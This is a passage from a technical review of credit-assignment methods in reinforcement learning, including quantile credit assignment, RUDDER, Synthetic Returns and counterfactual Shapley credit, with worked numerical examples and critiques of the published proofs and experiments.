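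In *Posterior Value Functions*, Nota, Thomas and Da Silva (2021) instead use later observations to infer the probabilities of the hidden parts of an earlier state, then average the value function over them. After A, the sensor identifies the weather and the baseline is 10.5 or 0.5. After B, sun and rain are still equally likely, so the baseline is 5.5. The baseline depends on the action, but the update stays unbiased because the baseline averages 5.5 after either one. The variance of the update falls from 6.25 to 3.13 because the method removes the luck whenever the agent chooses A.

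Mesnard and colleagues describe a general version called generative CCA. The learner trains a model in which a later quantity, such as the return or the next observations, depends on the state, the action and a random input ε that is independent of the action. It then infers the probabilities of ε's possible values from what happened. They proved that a single random draw from these inferred probabilities is independent of the action, and that V(s,ε) averaged over them is a valid baseline. The inferred probabilities depend on the action, but their average over many episodes approaches the original probabilities of ε, whichever action the agent took.

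The proof assumes that the model and the inference are exact. If the sensor were slightly biased towards sun and the model did not account for it, the average baseline after A would no longer be 5.5, and the error would bias the update. CCA needs a reliable action predictor instead of such a model.

Nota and colleagues state that their baselines never increase the variance of the policy gradient above that of traditional ones. The coin bet appears to be a counterexample when the coin lands before the bet and the agent sees it only afterwards. The inferred state is then certain, so the posterior value equals the coin-conditional value that made the gradient noisier. The guarantee must therefore depend on further conditions or refer to the variance of the signal rather than the gradient.

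### Quantile credit assignment

Mesnard, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Quantile Credit Assignment*, measure luck by the rank of the return. For each action, the returns that can follow it form a distribution. A return at the 90th percentile of that distribution was a lucky one for that action, and a return at the 10th percentile was unlucky. The method (QCA) compares the return with what the other actions would have earned at the same percentile:

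signal = G − Σ_b π(b|s) · Q(s,b,τ), where Q(s,a,τ) = G

Q(s,b,τ) is the return at quantile level τ after action b in state s. The learner finds the quantile level of the observed return for the action taken, then averages the returns of all actions at that level.

In the weather example, a return of 11 is in the upper half of the returns for A. The upper half of the returns for B is 10, so the baseline is 10.5 and the signal is +0.5. The signal equals the true advantage for all four outcomes, although the learner has not observed the weather. The method also works for the coin bet, where a win is in the upper half for either bet, so the baseline after a win is +1 and the signal is zero. In the medical example, pairing outcomes by rank produces the model with the lower variance.

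The level satisfies CCA's independence condition automatically. Whatever the action, the return is equally likely to fall at any level of that action's own distribution, so knowing the level does not help to identify the action. QCA therefore needs no action predictor and no independence loss. The signal's variance falls by exactly

E[(Σ_b π(b|s)·Q(s,b,τ) − V(s))²]

which is 25 in the weather example and reduces the signal's variance from 25.25 to 0.25. As with CCA, this result covers the signal and not the whole gradient.

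Some luck remains when one action is riskier than another. Suppose good and bad luck are equally likely, and that A pays +1 or −1 and B pays +3 or −3 accordingly. Both actions average 0. With good luck the baseline is 2, so the signal is −1 for A and +1 for B. With bad luck the signs are reversed. The baseline reduces the mean square of the signal from 5 to 1, but the agent still shifts towards B after good luck and towards A after bad luck.

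QCA's main weakness is that it is unbiased only if the quantiles are exact. A network that had not yet learned to distinguish A from B would predict the same quantiles for both. The predicted return at the observed quantile level would then be G for every action, so the baseline would equal the return and the learning signal would be zero. An ordinary state baseline never causes this problem, however inaccurate it is.

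The network predicts a few quantiles for each action (5 in the experiments) and trains with a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 0.9 quantile, the loss penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate up until 90% of returns fall below it. The learner interpolates between the predicted quantiles to find τ.

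A second version, hindsight QCA (HQCA), trains another network to predict τ from the rest of the episode. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of a commuter who chooses between several routes home. Bad weather slows traffic on all of them, so the weather indicates the level of luck whichever route the commuter took. Information such as the weather would add nothing if the quantiles were exact, because the return would already determine τ. It helps while the quantiles are still inaccurate, because what the network learns about the weather on one route also applies to the others.

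### A second test of CCA

The 2023 experiments also retested CCA, though not independently, because the 2023 and 2021 papers share a first author and several other authors. The experiments used 20 seeds per method and included a policy gradient whose critic learned quantiles but used only their mean as the baseline. This control separates the benefit of training on quantiles from the benefit of using them to measure luck.

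The experiments used three tasks. In a new high-variance Key-to-Door, each of the ten apples is worth −8 or 8.2 at random. A perfect agent averages a total of 1 from the apples and 1 from the door. In Random Key-to-Door, the agent receives random rewards with a standard deviation of 1 at every step in the middle room, whatever it does. In the third task, the agent repeatedly picks one of two coloured squares and receives 1 or 0 plus noise between 0 and 5. The next room shows a colour that reveals how large the noise was.

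| Method | High-variance Key-to-Door | Random Key-to-Door | Noise revealed later (correct choices out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | fails | fails | about 4.5 |
| Quantile critic, mean only | some progress | solves | about 4.5 |
| QCA | much better | solves | slightly above 4.5 |
| HQCA | solves | solves | close to 9 |
| CCA | solves | fails | close to 9 |

CCA's failure in Random Key-to-Door is the most informative result because the random rewards are the kind of luck CCA should remove. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that CCA has to reconstruct the whole return from a long series of random rewards, while QCA only has to learn the shape of a bell curve. But the critic that used only the mean also solved this task, so training on quantiles, rather than correcting for luck, produced much of the benefit.

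They also found CCA harder to tune and more variable between runs than HQCA on the high-variance task, and attributed its instability to the independence loss. They reported spending no more time tuning the new methods than the old ones.

The third task shows the limits of using the return alone. QCA would remove all the noise if it had exact quantiles, because the noise has the same distribution for both squares. But it has to learn the distribution of returns for each choice in each of the many colour pairs before it can tell how much of a reward came from luck. CCA and HQCA can learn once what each colour in the second room reveals about the noise and apply that to every pair.

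## Redistributing delayed rewards to earlier steps

Hindsight baselines subtract the luck from a delayed reward but don't change when it arrives. Reward redistribution replaces the late reward with rewards at the steps where the expected return changed. An agent that picks up the key to a treasure then receives most of the treasure's value immediately, so it needs to look only one step ahead to learn that the key was worth taking.

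The best-known method of this kind is RUDDER ("return decomposition for delayed rewards"), from Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018). They proved that a learner relying on temporal-difference errors may need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. Learning from complete returns avoids that problem, but those returns include the luck of everything that happens during the delay.

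### How RUDDER pays each step

RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict an episode's final return from each prefix of the episode, meaning all the states and actions so far. If Ĝ(t) is the prediction after the action at step t, the agent receives

payment(t) = Ĝ(t) − Ĝ(t−1)

with the prediction before the first step set to zero. The payments telescope, so they add up to the last prediction. If that prediction differs from the actual return, RUDDER pays the difference as a correction after the final step.

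With the correction, the redistributed rewards in every episode add up to exactly the original return. Every policy therefore has the same expected return as before, and the optimal policy stays optimal however poor the predictions are. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the original and redistributed processes return-equivalent. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which uses RUDDER as a baseline, describes a version whose redistributed rewards add up to the network's final prediction. That prediction only approximates the return, so the guarantee is also approximate.

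The guarantee also requires undiscounted rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps counts as about 3.7 at the start of the episode. Moving it to the first step would make it count as 10, and that could change which policy is best.

Learning speed depends on a stricter condition. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected total of future redistributed rewards is zero after every state and action. The agent can then judge an action by its immediate reward alone. They proved that a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward at each step is Q(now) − Q(previous), the change in the action value of the original task. Like the luck term, an optimal redistribution becomes outdated as the policy improves, though it still preserves the best policy.

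When no reward arrives in between, this difference is the temporal-difference error of a learned Q. The LSTM, however, learns it from complete episodes instead of from its own later estimates. Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tried using an LSTM as an ordinary value function, but this failed. On one task, the LSTM's predictions were still too inaccurate for a value function when RUDDER had already solved the task. They explain that early predictions are hard to learn because the return is so uncertain at the start of an episode. The return is less uncertain near the end, and the prediction errors there trained the LSTM to store key events from the start of the episode, even while its early predictions were still poor. Taking differences also helps, because consecutive predictions rely on the same stored memory and so tend to share the same error, which the subtraction cancels. A network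 without memory has to predict the return afresh at every step, and its changing errors would appear as spurious rewards.

Credit can also shift from earlier actions to later states. If the total in the weather example arrives at the end, the last state has to record both the action and the weather. A network could then predict the return perfectly from that state without using the earlier action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore give the LSTM the changes between consecutive steps. A marker that shows the agent has the key stays on for the rest of the episode but changes only when the agent picks the key up, so the LSTM has to store the event at that moment. In the Atari version, training also penalises wrong predictions at every step, which encourages the LSTM to recognise such events early.

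### Where the luck goes

For a single delayed, undiscounted reward and an exact predictor, the payment can be written in terms of skill and luck. No reward arrives between two consecutive steps, so the previous action value is the average value of the states that could have followed:

Q(previous) = E[V(s′) | previous state and action]

Here s′ is the current state. Adding and subtracting V(s′) gives

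Q(now) − Q(previous) = [V(s′) − E[V(s′) | previous state and action]] + [Q(now) − V(s′)]

The first bracket is Pan and Schölkopf's luck term B for the transition into the current state, and the second is the advantage of the current action. Each redistributed reward is therefore the luck in reaching a state plus the skill of the action taken there. The first redistributed reward is V plus the first advantage, and the correction at the end contains any luck in the final reward. Together, the redistributed rewards and the correction reproduce the skill-and-luck identity term by term.

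In the weather example, suppose the weather becomes visible one step after the choice and the total arrives at the end:

| Action | Weather | Payment for the choice | Payment when the weather appears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sun | 6 | +5 | 11 |
| A | rain | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| B | sun | 5 | +5 | 10 |
| B | rain | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The coin's payment is still in the table, in its own column. Whether it affects the choice between A and B depends on how the learner uses the payments. If the learner uses only the immediate payment and subtracts V, the signals are +0.5 and −0.5, which are the true advantages. If it adds up all the payments that follow the choice, it gets 11, 1, 10 and 0 again, so redistribution has not reduced the noise.

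When the predictor is wrong, the redistributed reward at step t can be biased, like a one-step critic's estimate. The sum of redistributed rewards from step t onwards stays unbiased, like the full return, because it always equals G − Ĝ(t−1), the return minus a baseline fixed before the action. The learner can again use generalized advantage estimation to interpolate between the two.

Using only the immediate redistributed reward removes the luck that follows an action but adds the luck that came just before it, and the added luck can be worse. Suppose an agent picks at random between a safe route that always reaches a treasure room and a gamble that reaches it half the time. In the room, it picks at random between options worth 11 and 10. The room's value is 10.5 and the gamble's is 5.25, so an agent that arrives by gambling has had +5.25 of luck. Its redistributed reward in the room is therefore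 5.75 or 4.75, while an agent that took the safe route receives +0.5 or −0.5 for the same two options.

A baseline that depends only on the room averages the luck over both routes. Two thirds of visits come from the safe route, so the average is 1.75, and subtracting it leaves signals that are 1.75 too low after the safe route and 3.5 too high after the gamble. The original return minus V(room) would always have been +0.5 or −0.5. A baseline that also depends on the previous state and action can instead subtract 0 after the safe route and 5.25 after the gamble, which makes the signals the exact advantages. This adds no bias because the luck is already known when the agent chooses its next action.

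Even without this baseline, redistribution on average preserves the differences in Q-value between actions in the same state. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the expected redistributed reward for an action is Q(s,a) minus an amount that depends only on the state.

### RUDDER's experiments

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built three small tasks with delayed rewards, measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best possible return, and ran each setting 100 times.

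The task closest to the weather example is called The Choice. The agent picks one of two branches of a tree and then moves down it at random. Each point it passes adds a fixed amount to a reward that arrives only at the bottom, so most of the return comes from chance after the decision. RUDDER found the better branch significantly faster than averaging complete returns did, at every delay tested. In a second task, the agent had to defuse a bomb. Doing so gave a reward of 1,000 at the end with probability one half, while running away gave small immediate rewards. RUDDER was again the fastest at every delay.

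In the Trace-Back task, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately. RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes on average to learn the task. Q(λ), a standard method that passes rewards backwards over several steps at once, needed about 187,000. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the original ones, and its best variant needed about 36,000 episodes even though the extra rewards came from RUDDER's redistribution. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute this to the original late reward, which shaping leaves in place and which the learner still has to trace back to the first moves.

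They then added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games, with three runs per game. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. They singled out the first four games below because the rewards are delayed and exploration is less of an obstacle:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
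| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |

In Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine, RUDDER moved reward to surfacing for oxygen, which otherwise earns none. In Hero, spuriously redistributed rewards halved the score. According to the RUDDER paper, the method may not help when rewards are prompt, because the LSTM takes time to train.

These games show that redistribution can work with delayed rewards, but they are nearly deterministic, so they don't test how it copes with luck. The Atari design might cope badly because its LSTM trained on a small buffer that favoured episodes with surprising or extreme returns. In the weather example, a buffer that kept only the most extreme returns, 11 and 0, would contain only sunny days for A and only rainy days for B. The LSTM would then predict 11 after A and 0 after B, attributing the whole effect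 of the weather to the agent's skill. The three small tasks did not use the buffer.

### When rewards are rare

A predictor cannot learn what leads to success from data that contains no successes. The Atari version does not train the LSTM until the buffer holds at least 32 samples and their returns differ. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never scored, so there was no reward to redistribute.

When an agent succeeds once by luck, the buffer keeps the episode so that the LSTM can train on it repeatedly. RUDDER also makes some of its agents explore for long stretches while avoiding actions to which the policy assigns very low probability, which gives late rewards more time to appear. Where exploration isn't enough, Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest filling the buffer with human demonstrations. Even a failed demonstration can be useful, because redistribution gives positive reward to its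 key actions and negative reward to the mistakes that spoiled it. *Latent Reward* (2024) lists a 2020 method by Patil and colleagues that builds on RUDDER by aligning demonstrations with one another.

### Synthetic Returns

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, split up each individual reward instead of the whole return. Their method keeps a memory of every state in the episode so far and learns how much each one adds to a later reward. It does this by minimising

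[ r(t) − g(s_t) · Σ c(s_k) − b(s_t) ]²

where the sum runs over all earlier states. The term b(s_t) is the part of the reward that the current state explains by itself, c(s_k) is the contribution of an earlier state, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that determines whether the past matters at this point. Because c needs only one state as input, the agent can compute it on arrival, long before the reward. It then learns from

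α · c(s_t) + β · r(t)

where α and β are fixed weights. Raposo and colleagues call c the synthetic return.

In the weather example with the total paid at the end, an exact fit has b = 5.5, c = ±0.5 for having chosen A or B, and c = ±5 for sun or rain. The c values are again the skill and luck terms. As with RUDDER, the luck is separated but not removed, and it still affects the credit for the choice if the learner adds up later payments with little discounting.

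Raposo and colleagues added synthetic returns to IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that trains on many machines at once. In a version of the game Catch, the agent had to catch 20 falling balls and received its score only at the end. With synthetic returns, it caught all 20 after 60 million steps, while plain IMPALA averaged 13 after 200 million. In a Key-to-Door task with 60 steps of apple collecting between the key and the door, only the agent with synthetic returns learned to take the key consistently, and c spiked when it took the key. Each apple was worth 1, so this task tested distraction more than luck. These results come from four runs per agent.

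The most striking result was in Skiing, where RUDDER had made no difference. The game applies the total penalty for missed gates at the end. The agent reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while the best run of Agent57, the first deep-learning agent to reach that level, took 43.5 billion. However, the reported curves are the best four of 40 runs with randomly drawn settings, and Raposo and colleagues describe substantial variation between runs. The method can therefore solve Skiing, but these results don't show that it does so reliably.

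### When association is not cause

Synthetic Returns learns which states *predict* a reward, but a state can predict a reward without helping to cause it. Suppose an agent hears the weather forecast each morning and goes to the beach exactly when the forecast is sunny. The forecast is always right, and every sunny evening brings a reward of 10, whether or not the agent went to the beach. Because sunny forecasts and beach trips always occur together, the regression fits equally well if it assigns all 10 to the forecast, all 10 to the beach, or any split between them. If it credits the beach, the agent will also receive a synthetic reward for going there in the rain, and the regression can correct this only after enough rainy trips.

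Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, their method does not determine which one gets the credit. They describe a variant that would fit the earliest state first and leave later states only the remainder, but they did not test it. RUDDER's predictions already follow the order of events. An exact predictor would raise its estimate to 10 at the forecast and keep it there when the agent reached the beach.

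Synthetic Returns also lacks RUDDER's guarantee about the optimal policy, because the rewards it assigns need not add up to the return. If a reward follows soon after the state that predicts it, the agent receives credit for it twice, through c and through the reward itself. Raposo and colleagues found no problem in practice, which they attribute to the low discount factors they used. The gate causes the opposite error, too little credit, because it is based on the assumption that each state matters for only one later event. A key that opens three identical doors would earn credit for only one.

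### Later decompositions

Several later methods drop the sequence model and learn a proxy reward r̂(s,a) for each step. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two extremes. One fits the proxies by least squares so that their sum matches the return, which requires processing whole episodes. The other spreads the return, including the part due to luck, evenly over the steps.

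*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) lies between them. It draws K of an episode's T steps at random, adds up their proxies, and multiplies by T/K to estimate the full sum. The average squared error of this estimate is

(G − Σ r̂)² + Var(estimate)

The first term is the ordinary least-squares error. The second is zero when all the proxies in an episode are equal, so small samples push the solution towards spreading the return evenly across the steps. The method takes less computation than fitting whole episodes. In the reported experiments, it learned faster and reached better policies than earlier redistribution methods.

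Whether proxy rewards remove luck depends on what the agent can observe. If no state reveals the weather, the best proxies are 6 for A and 5 for B, and the effect of the coin flip averages out as it would in a learned Q. If a later state reveals the weather, that state's proxy includes the difference of 10 between sun and rain, so summing the proxies gives a return that includes the luck again.

This luck term is zero when a language model writes out its reasoning, because the next state is just the old text plus whatever the model added. Q(now) − Q(previous) is therefore exactly the advantage of the new passage. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's condition for an optimal redistribution in this setting. It rewards each segment of the reasoning by the change in action value, which it estimates using known reference answers.

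The evidence is less favourable to learned decompositions in noisy environments. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, argue that RUDDER and Synthetic Returns confuse the agent's influence with chance. They found that both methods did worse on a 100-step task when noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward. Their criticism is correct for the redistributed rewards, which contain B as well as A, but it doesn't rule out a learner that subtracts the known part of the luck before using them.

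Another way to avoid mistaking association for cause is to specify the possible causes in advance. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) does this for a system that sends people suggestions to exercise. Its causal graph has a path for benefits, which runs through how much people expect to enjoy the activity and how active they are. A second path, for burdens, runs through the loss of engagement when suggestions are too frequent or badly timed. The method splits a weekly reward across the week's 12 decisions, using measurements along these paths that arrive after each decision. The graph excludes influences that its designers consider impossible, but chance can still affect the measurements. For example, if a sunny afternoon makes someone more active, a split based on activity alone would credit the suggestion that happened to come before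 it.

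## Counterfactual Shapley values and a direct test of skill against luck

RUDDER and Synthetic Returns learn from recorded episodes which steps predict the return. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li and colleagues test the influence of actions directly by changing some of an episode's actions, simulating what would have happened, and dividing the resulting change in return among the actions. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim had developed the underlying measure in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (2025) to explain why an outcome occurred. *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a similar name but describes a different method, which explains an agent's choices.

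### Replaying an episode with other actions

The learner takes a recorded episode, picks a set Z of its steps, and runs the episode again from the same starting state:

- At each step in Z, it draws a new action from a baseline policy.
- At any other step, it repeats the recorded action if the replay is still in the recorded state. If not, it draws an action from the current policy.
- If the state and action both match the record, the recorded reward and next state occur again. If either differs, the simulator draws new ones.

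During training, the baseline policy is the agent's current policy, so a redrawn action may match the recorded one. A replay can also leave the recorded path and return to it by chance, after which the recorded events apply again.

The effect of the actions in Z is

f(Z) = G − G(Z)

where G is the recorded return and G(Z) is the return of the replay. Any luck that occurs in both runs cancels. The method therefore needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, which Li and colleagues list as its main limitation.

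### Dividing the difference

Changing one action at a time is not enough to assign credit when actions depend on each other. If getting a treasure requires both picking up a key and opening a door, removing either action loses the whole treasure, so each action would get full credit.

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divide a team's earnings among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time. Each member's share is the amount by which the total rises when that member joins, averaged over every possible order. Here the members are the T actions of an episode, and the credit of action t is

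φ(t) = Σ |Z|!·(T − |Z| − 1)!/T! · [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)], summed over all sets Z that exclude t

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of Z come before t. The credits add up to the recorded return minus the return of a replay in which every action is redrawn.

A two-step version of Li and colleagues' main task shows the arithmetic. The first action chooses between a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, the second action earns a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On the luck branch, a fair coin lands immediately and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the second action has no effect. The agent chooses each action at random with equal probability.

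Suppose the agent took the skill branch, chose correctly and earned 1. The average results of the three possible replays are:

- Redrawing only the last action gives 0.5, so f({2}) = 0.5.
- Redrawing only the first action keeps the agent on the skill branch half of the time, where it repeats the correct choice and earns 1. Otherwise it lands on the luck branch, which pays 0.5 on average. The overall average is 0.75, so f({1}) = 0.25.
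- Redrawing both gives 0.5, so f({1,2}) = 0.5.

With two actions, there are only two orders. The first action's credit is ½·0.25 + ½·(0.5 − 0.5) = 0.125, and the last action's credit is ½·0.5 + ½·(0.5 − 0.25) = 0.375. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives:

| Branch | Outcome | Return | Credit, first action | Credit, last action | Advantage, first action | Advantage, last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
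| skill | right choice | 1 | +0.125 | +0.375 | 0 | +0.5 |
| skill | wrong choice | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.5 |
| luck | coin wins | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| luck | coin loses | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Four criteria for causal credit

Li and colleagues propose four conditions that a method of assigning credit should meet:

- *Admissibility*: an action that did not affect the outcome gets no credit.
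- *Power*: an action that did affect the outcome gets some credit, positive or negative.
- *Normality*: for equal effects, an action gets more credit if the baseline policy was more likely to have done something else that would have changed the result.
- *Effect scaling*: for the same baseline policy, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

In their own ratings, no earlier method meets all four. Quantile credit assignment comes closest, since with exact quantiles it fails only on normality.

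They state that Shapley credits meet all four, but the proof for power wrongly assumes that a sum is nonzero if one of its terms is. Positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose the coin on the luck branch wins 75% of the time instead of 50%. After a correct choice on the skill branch, f({1}) is 0.125, f({2}) is 0.5 and f({1,2}) is 0.375. The first action's credit is then ½·0.125 + ½·(0.375 − 0.5) = 0, even though that action determined which branch the agent entered.

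The normality criterion makes credit relative to a baseline policy, as Li and colleagues illustrate with DoorKey, a small grid world. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes at least 13 steps. With a random policy as the baseline, nearly every step on the best path earned similar credit, because one mistake could ruin the attempt. Credit tapered off after the door, when even a random agent might reach the goal by chance. When the baseline was instead a policy that walks straight towards the goal but ignores keys and doors, the steps after the door earned almost nothing, because the baseline would have taken them anyway. Under both baselines, picking up the key earned about as much as opening the door five steps later.

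### Estimating every credit from one replay

An episode of 100 steps has about 10³⁰ possible sets of actions, far too many to replay. Li and colleagues reduce the cost by using each replay to update the credit of every action. Suppose a replay redraws k of the T actions, and the learner chooses sets of that size with probability q(k). Their estimator then simplifies to

- +f(Z) / (k·q(k)) for each redrawn action
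- −f(Z) / ((T − k)·q(k)) for each action left alone

Averaged over many replays, these estimates equal the Shapley values. Li and colleagues choose q(k) to keep the variance low, which favours very small and very large sets. One replay gives an estimate for all T actions, and the computation it requires grows linearly with the length of the episode.

Individual estimates are very noisy, however. After a correct choice in the two-step example, a single replay always gives an estimate of −1.5, 0 or +1.5 for each action, while the exact credits are 0.125 and 0.375. In a 100-step episode, when a replay redraws just one action, the estimator multiplies the change in return by about 28 to get that action's credit.

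A single replay also gives credit to actions that made no difference. Whenever its return differs from the recorded one, all T actions receive a nonzero estimate, and the estimates for irrelevant actions average to zero only over many replays. Li and colleagues argue that their method reduces variance because only the few actions that matter contribute to the gradient. That argument applies to exact credits, not to the single-replay estimates they used in SkillLuck.

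They also describe a version that cuts each replay short and estimates the remainder with a learned value function, which has the same bias-variance trade-off as an ordinary critic.

### φ-PPO

φ-PPO is PPO with each reward replaced by the estimated credit of the action taken at that step. The learner applies generalized advantage estimation to the credits without discounting them, because the return they divide up is already discounted. It divides the resulting advantages by their standard deviation but does not subtract their mean.

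It also stores episodes and trains more often on those in which actions had large credits, a procedure called prioritized trajectory replay. Before reusing an episode, it recomputes the credits under the current policy. Li and colleagues say that no further correction for the change of policy is then needed. But an older policy chose the stored actions, so the average update from these episodes may not equal the current policy's gradient.

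Li and colleagues claim that multiplying each action's credit by its own score gives the true policy gradient on average, but their proof covers a different quantity, the sum of an episode's credits multiplied by the sum of its scores. The claim fails in the two-step example, where the true gradient for the last action is 0.125 but its own credit gives an average update of about 0.094. The missing quarter is in the first action's credit, which also depends on whether the last action was right. φ-PPO also leaves this part out, because it adds up credits only from the current step onwards. In this example, the bias makes the gradient step smaller without changing its direction.

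The proof that the best policy stays the same also requires the baseline policy to stay fixed while the agent's policy changes. If the baseline policy is always the agent's own policy, the total credit averages zero for every policy, so maximizing it can't identify the best one.

### The SkillLuck and Combinatorial Lock results

SkillLuck extends the two-step example to 100 steps. The first action picks either the skill branch or the luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward at the second step. The intermediate actions have no effect. Li and colleagues scaled the coin's reward so that a win on either branch has about the same discounted value. The best policy is to take the skill branch and then choose correctly, which is worth twice as much as the luck branch on average. In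 the noisy version, every step's reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 3.

Combinatorial Lock tests learning from delayed reward. The agent moves along a chain of 5 to 25 steps by choosing the correct action at each step, and receives a reward of 1 only at the end. At any point it can take a shortcut that ends the episode and gives slightly less than half as much reward after discounting. An agent choosing at random would complete a 25-step chain about once in 33 million attempts, so Li and colleagues gave every method one successful episode to start with.

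Li and colleagues plot φ-PPO against REINFORCE, PPO, both forms of hindsight credit assignment, CCA, COCOA, quantile credit assignment, RUDDER and Synthetic Returns. On SkillLuck, they also include Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values. The paper lists Hindsight-DICE among the methods compared, but neither plot shows it. A run counted as a success if, for 200 episodes in a row, the agent chose the best action with probability above 0.9 in every state where the choice mattered.

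| Test | Runs per setting | φ-PPO | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillLuck, no noise | 50 | slightly below the best | several match or beat φ-PPO; hindsight credit assignment fails |
| SkillLuck, noise of 3 | 50 | highest success rate | all do worse than φ-PPO; REINFORCE and PPO fail |
| Lock, 15 steps or more | 20 | works only with prioritized replay, and less well on the longest chains | all collapse |

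Hindsight credit assignment failed in SkillLuck because both branches end in the same observation, which contains no information about the first action. In the Lock, PPO with prioritized replay failed too, so neither the credits nor the replay buffer was enough on its own.

It is unsurprising that REINFORCE fails in the noisy SkillLuck task. The noise gives the discounted return a standard deviation of about 29, while the two branches differ by at most about 0.45. Even if the agent used all 3,000 of its episodes to compare average returns, half from each branch, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.

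The plots count episodes rather than simulated steps, which favours φ-PPO. In SkillLuck, φ-PPO used one replay per episode, which doubled the number of steps, but Li and colleagues report that it needed at most a quarter as many episodes. In the Lock, it used 16 replays per episode, and they acknowledge that it lost its advantage once they counted the simulated steps.

The Lock has no randomness apart from the agent's own choices, so only SkillLuck tests whether the method can deal with environmental luck.

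### How much credit should the first action get?

Li and colleagues argue that the first action deserves more credit on a skill trajectory than on a luck trajectory, and that only their method assigns this extra credit. But in the two-step example, when both trajectories end in a win, their formula gives the first action more credit after the lucky win (+0.25) than after the skilled one (+0.125).

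Averaged over right and wrong choices, the first action's credit on the skill branch is zero, the same as its average on the luck branch. The claimed order appears if we compare a skilled win with the average luck trajectory, but that comparison selects only successes on the skill branch while averaging over successes and failures on the luck branch.

The ordinary advantage of the first action is also zero, which is the correct learning signal for this policy. An agent that makes its last choice at random earns 0.5 on average from either branch, so it gains nothing by switching. If it learned to make the last choice correctly 90% of the time, the skill branch would be worth 0.9. If it still picked each branch with equal probability, the advantage of choosing skill would be +0.2. The advantage favours the skill branch as soon as the agent does better than chance on the last choice there.

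The advantage also gives the last action zero credit on the luck branch, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. So for a policy gradient, an exact advantage already separates skill from luck in this task. Li and colleagues want credit to describe how much each choice contributed to a particular result. That can help explain an episode, but improving a policy requires knowing which choice gives a higher return on average. The practical difficulty in SkillLuck is estimating the advantage from very noisy returns.

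### Which luck the replay cancels

Li and colleagues attribute φ-PPO's success in noisy SkillLuck to noise cancelling between the recorded episode and the replay. The amount that cancels depends on what happens to the noise when an action changes, and the paper is inconsistent about this.

In the weather example, suppose the agent chose A on a sunny day and earned 11. If the replay switches to B but keeps the weather sunny, the agent earns 10. With many such replays, the credits are the true advantages, +0.5 and −0.5. The paper's appendix has an almost identical example, in which a coin is worth 100 instead of 10 and stays the same for both actions.

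But the published replay rule draws a new reward whenever the action changes, so it would redraw the weather too. The credits for the four outcomes are then +3 and −2 for A and +2 and −3 for B. These still average to the true advantages but retain half the luck. With only one replay per episode, the mean square of the signal is 25.5, slightly worse than the 25.25 that remains after subtracting V.

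The rule also violates the admissibility criterion when a coin lands at the same time as an irrelevant action. If the coin in the two-step example landed with the last action, changing that action would redraw the coin. The last action would then get credit of about +0.19 after a win and −0.19 after a loss, although it does not affect the result.

In SkillLuck, the published rule works well for the last action on the skill branch, because a replay that changes only this action repeats the noise from all the earlier steps. It works much less well for the choice of branch, because changing the first action leads to different states, so the simulator redraws the noise at nearly every step.

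A test in the appendix shows the same problem more clearly. Only the first of 100 actions matters, and it changes the average final reward by 1, or about 0.37 after discounting. Every reward has noise with a standard deviation of 10, which gives the return a standard deviation of about 66. φ-PPO succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. φ-PPO's success is hard to explain if each change to the first action also redrew the later noise. The simulator may instead have reused each step's noise after the paths separated, as in the coin example.

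If so, φ-PPO benefited from comparing actions under the same luck. Li and colleagues count the extra steps, but none of the competing methods could replay an episode with different actions. They also did not test a simpler method that changes one action at a time under the same noise, which is how Moghaddasi computed difference rewards for the wildfire teams. Without that test, the results don't show how much the Shapley values contribute beyond the replays.

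Li and colleagues published the method in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026. No independent tests appear to exist yet. Their own comparisons all use tasks with a small set of discrete states, and they leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

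## Group baselines and hindsight credit for language-model agents

Replaying an episode with different actions takes a lot of compute when a language model must write text at every step. Training a critic is also demanding. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a critic about the same size as the policy needs a lot of memory. Many developers therefore use the group baselines mentioned earlier, which compare several attempts at the same task.

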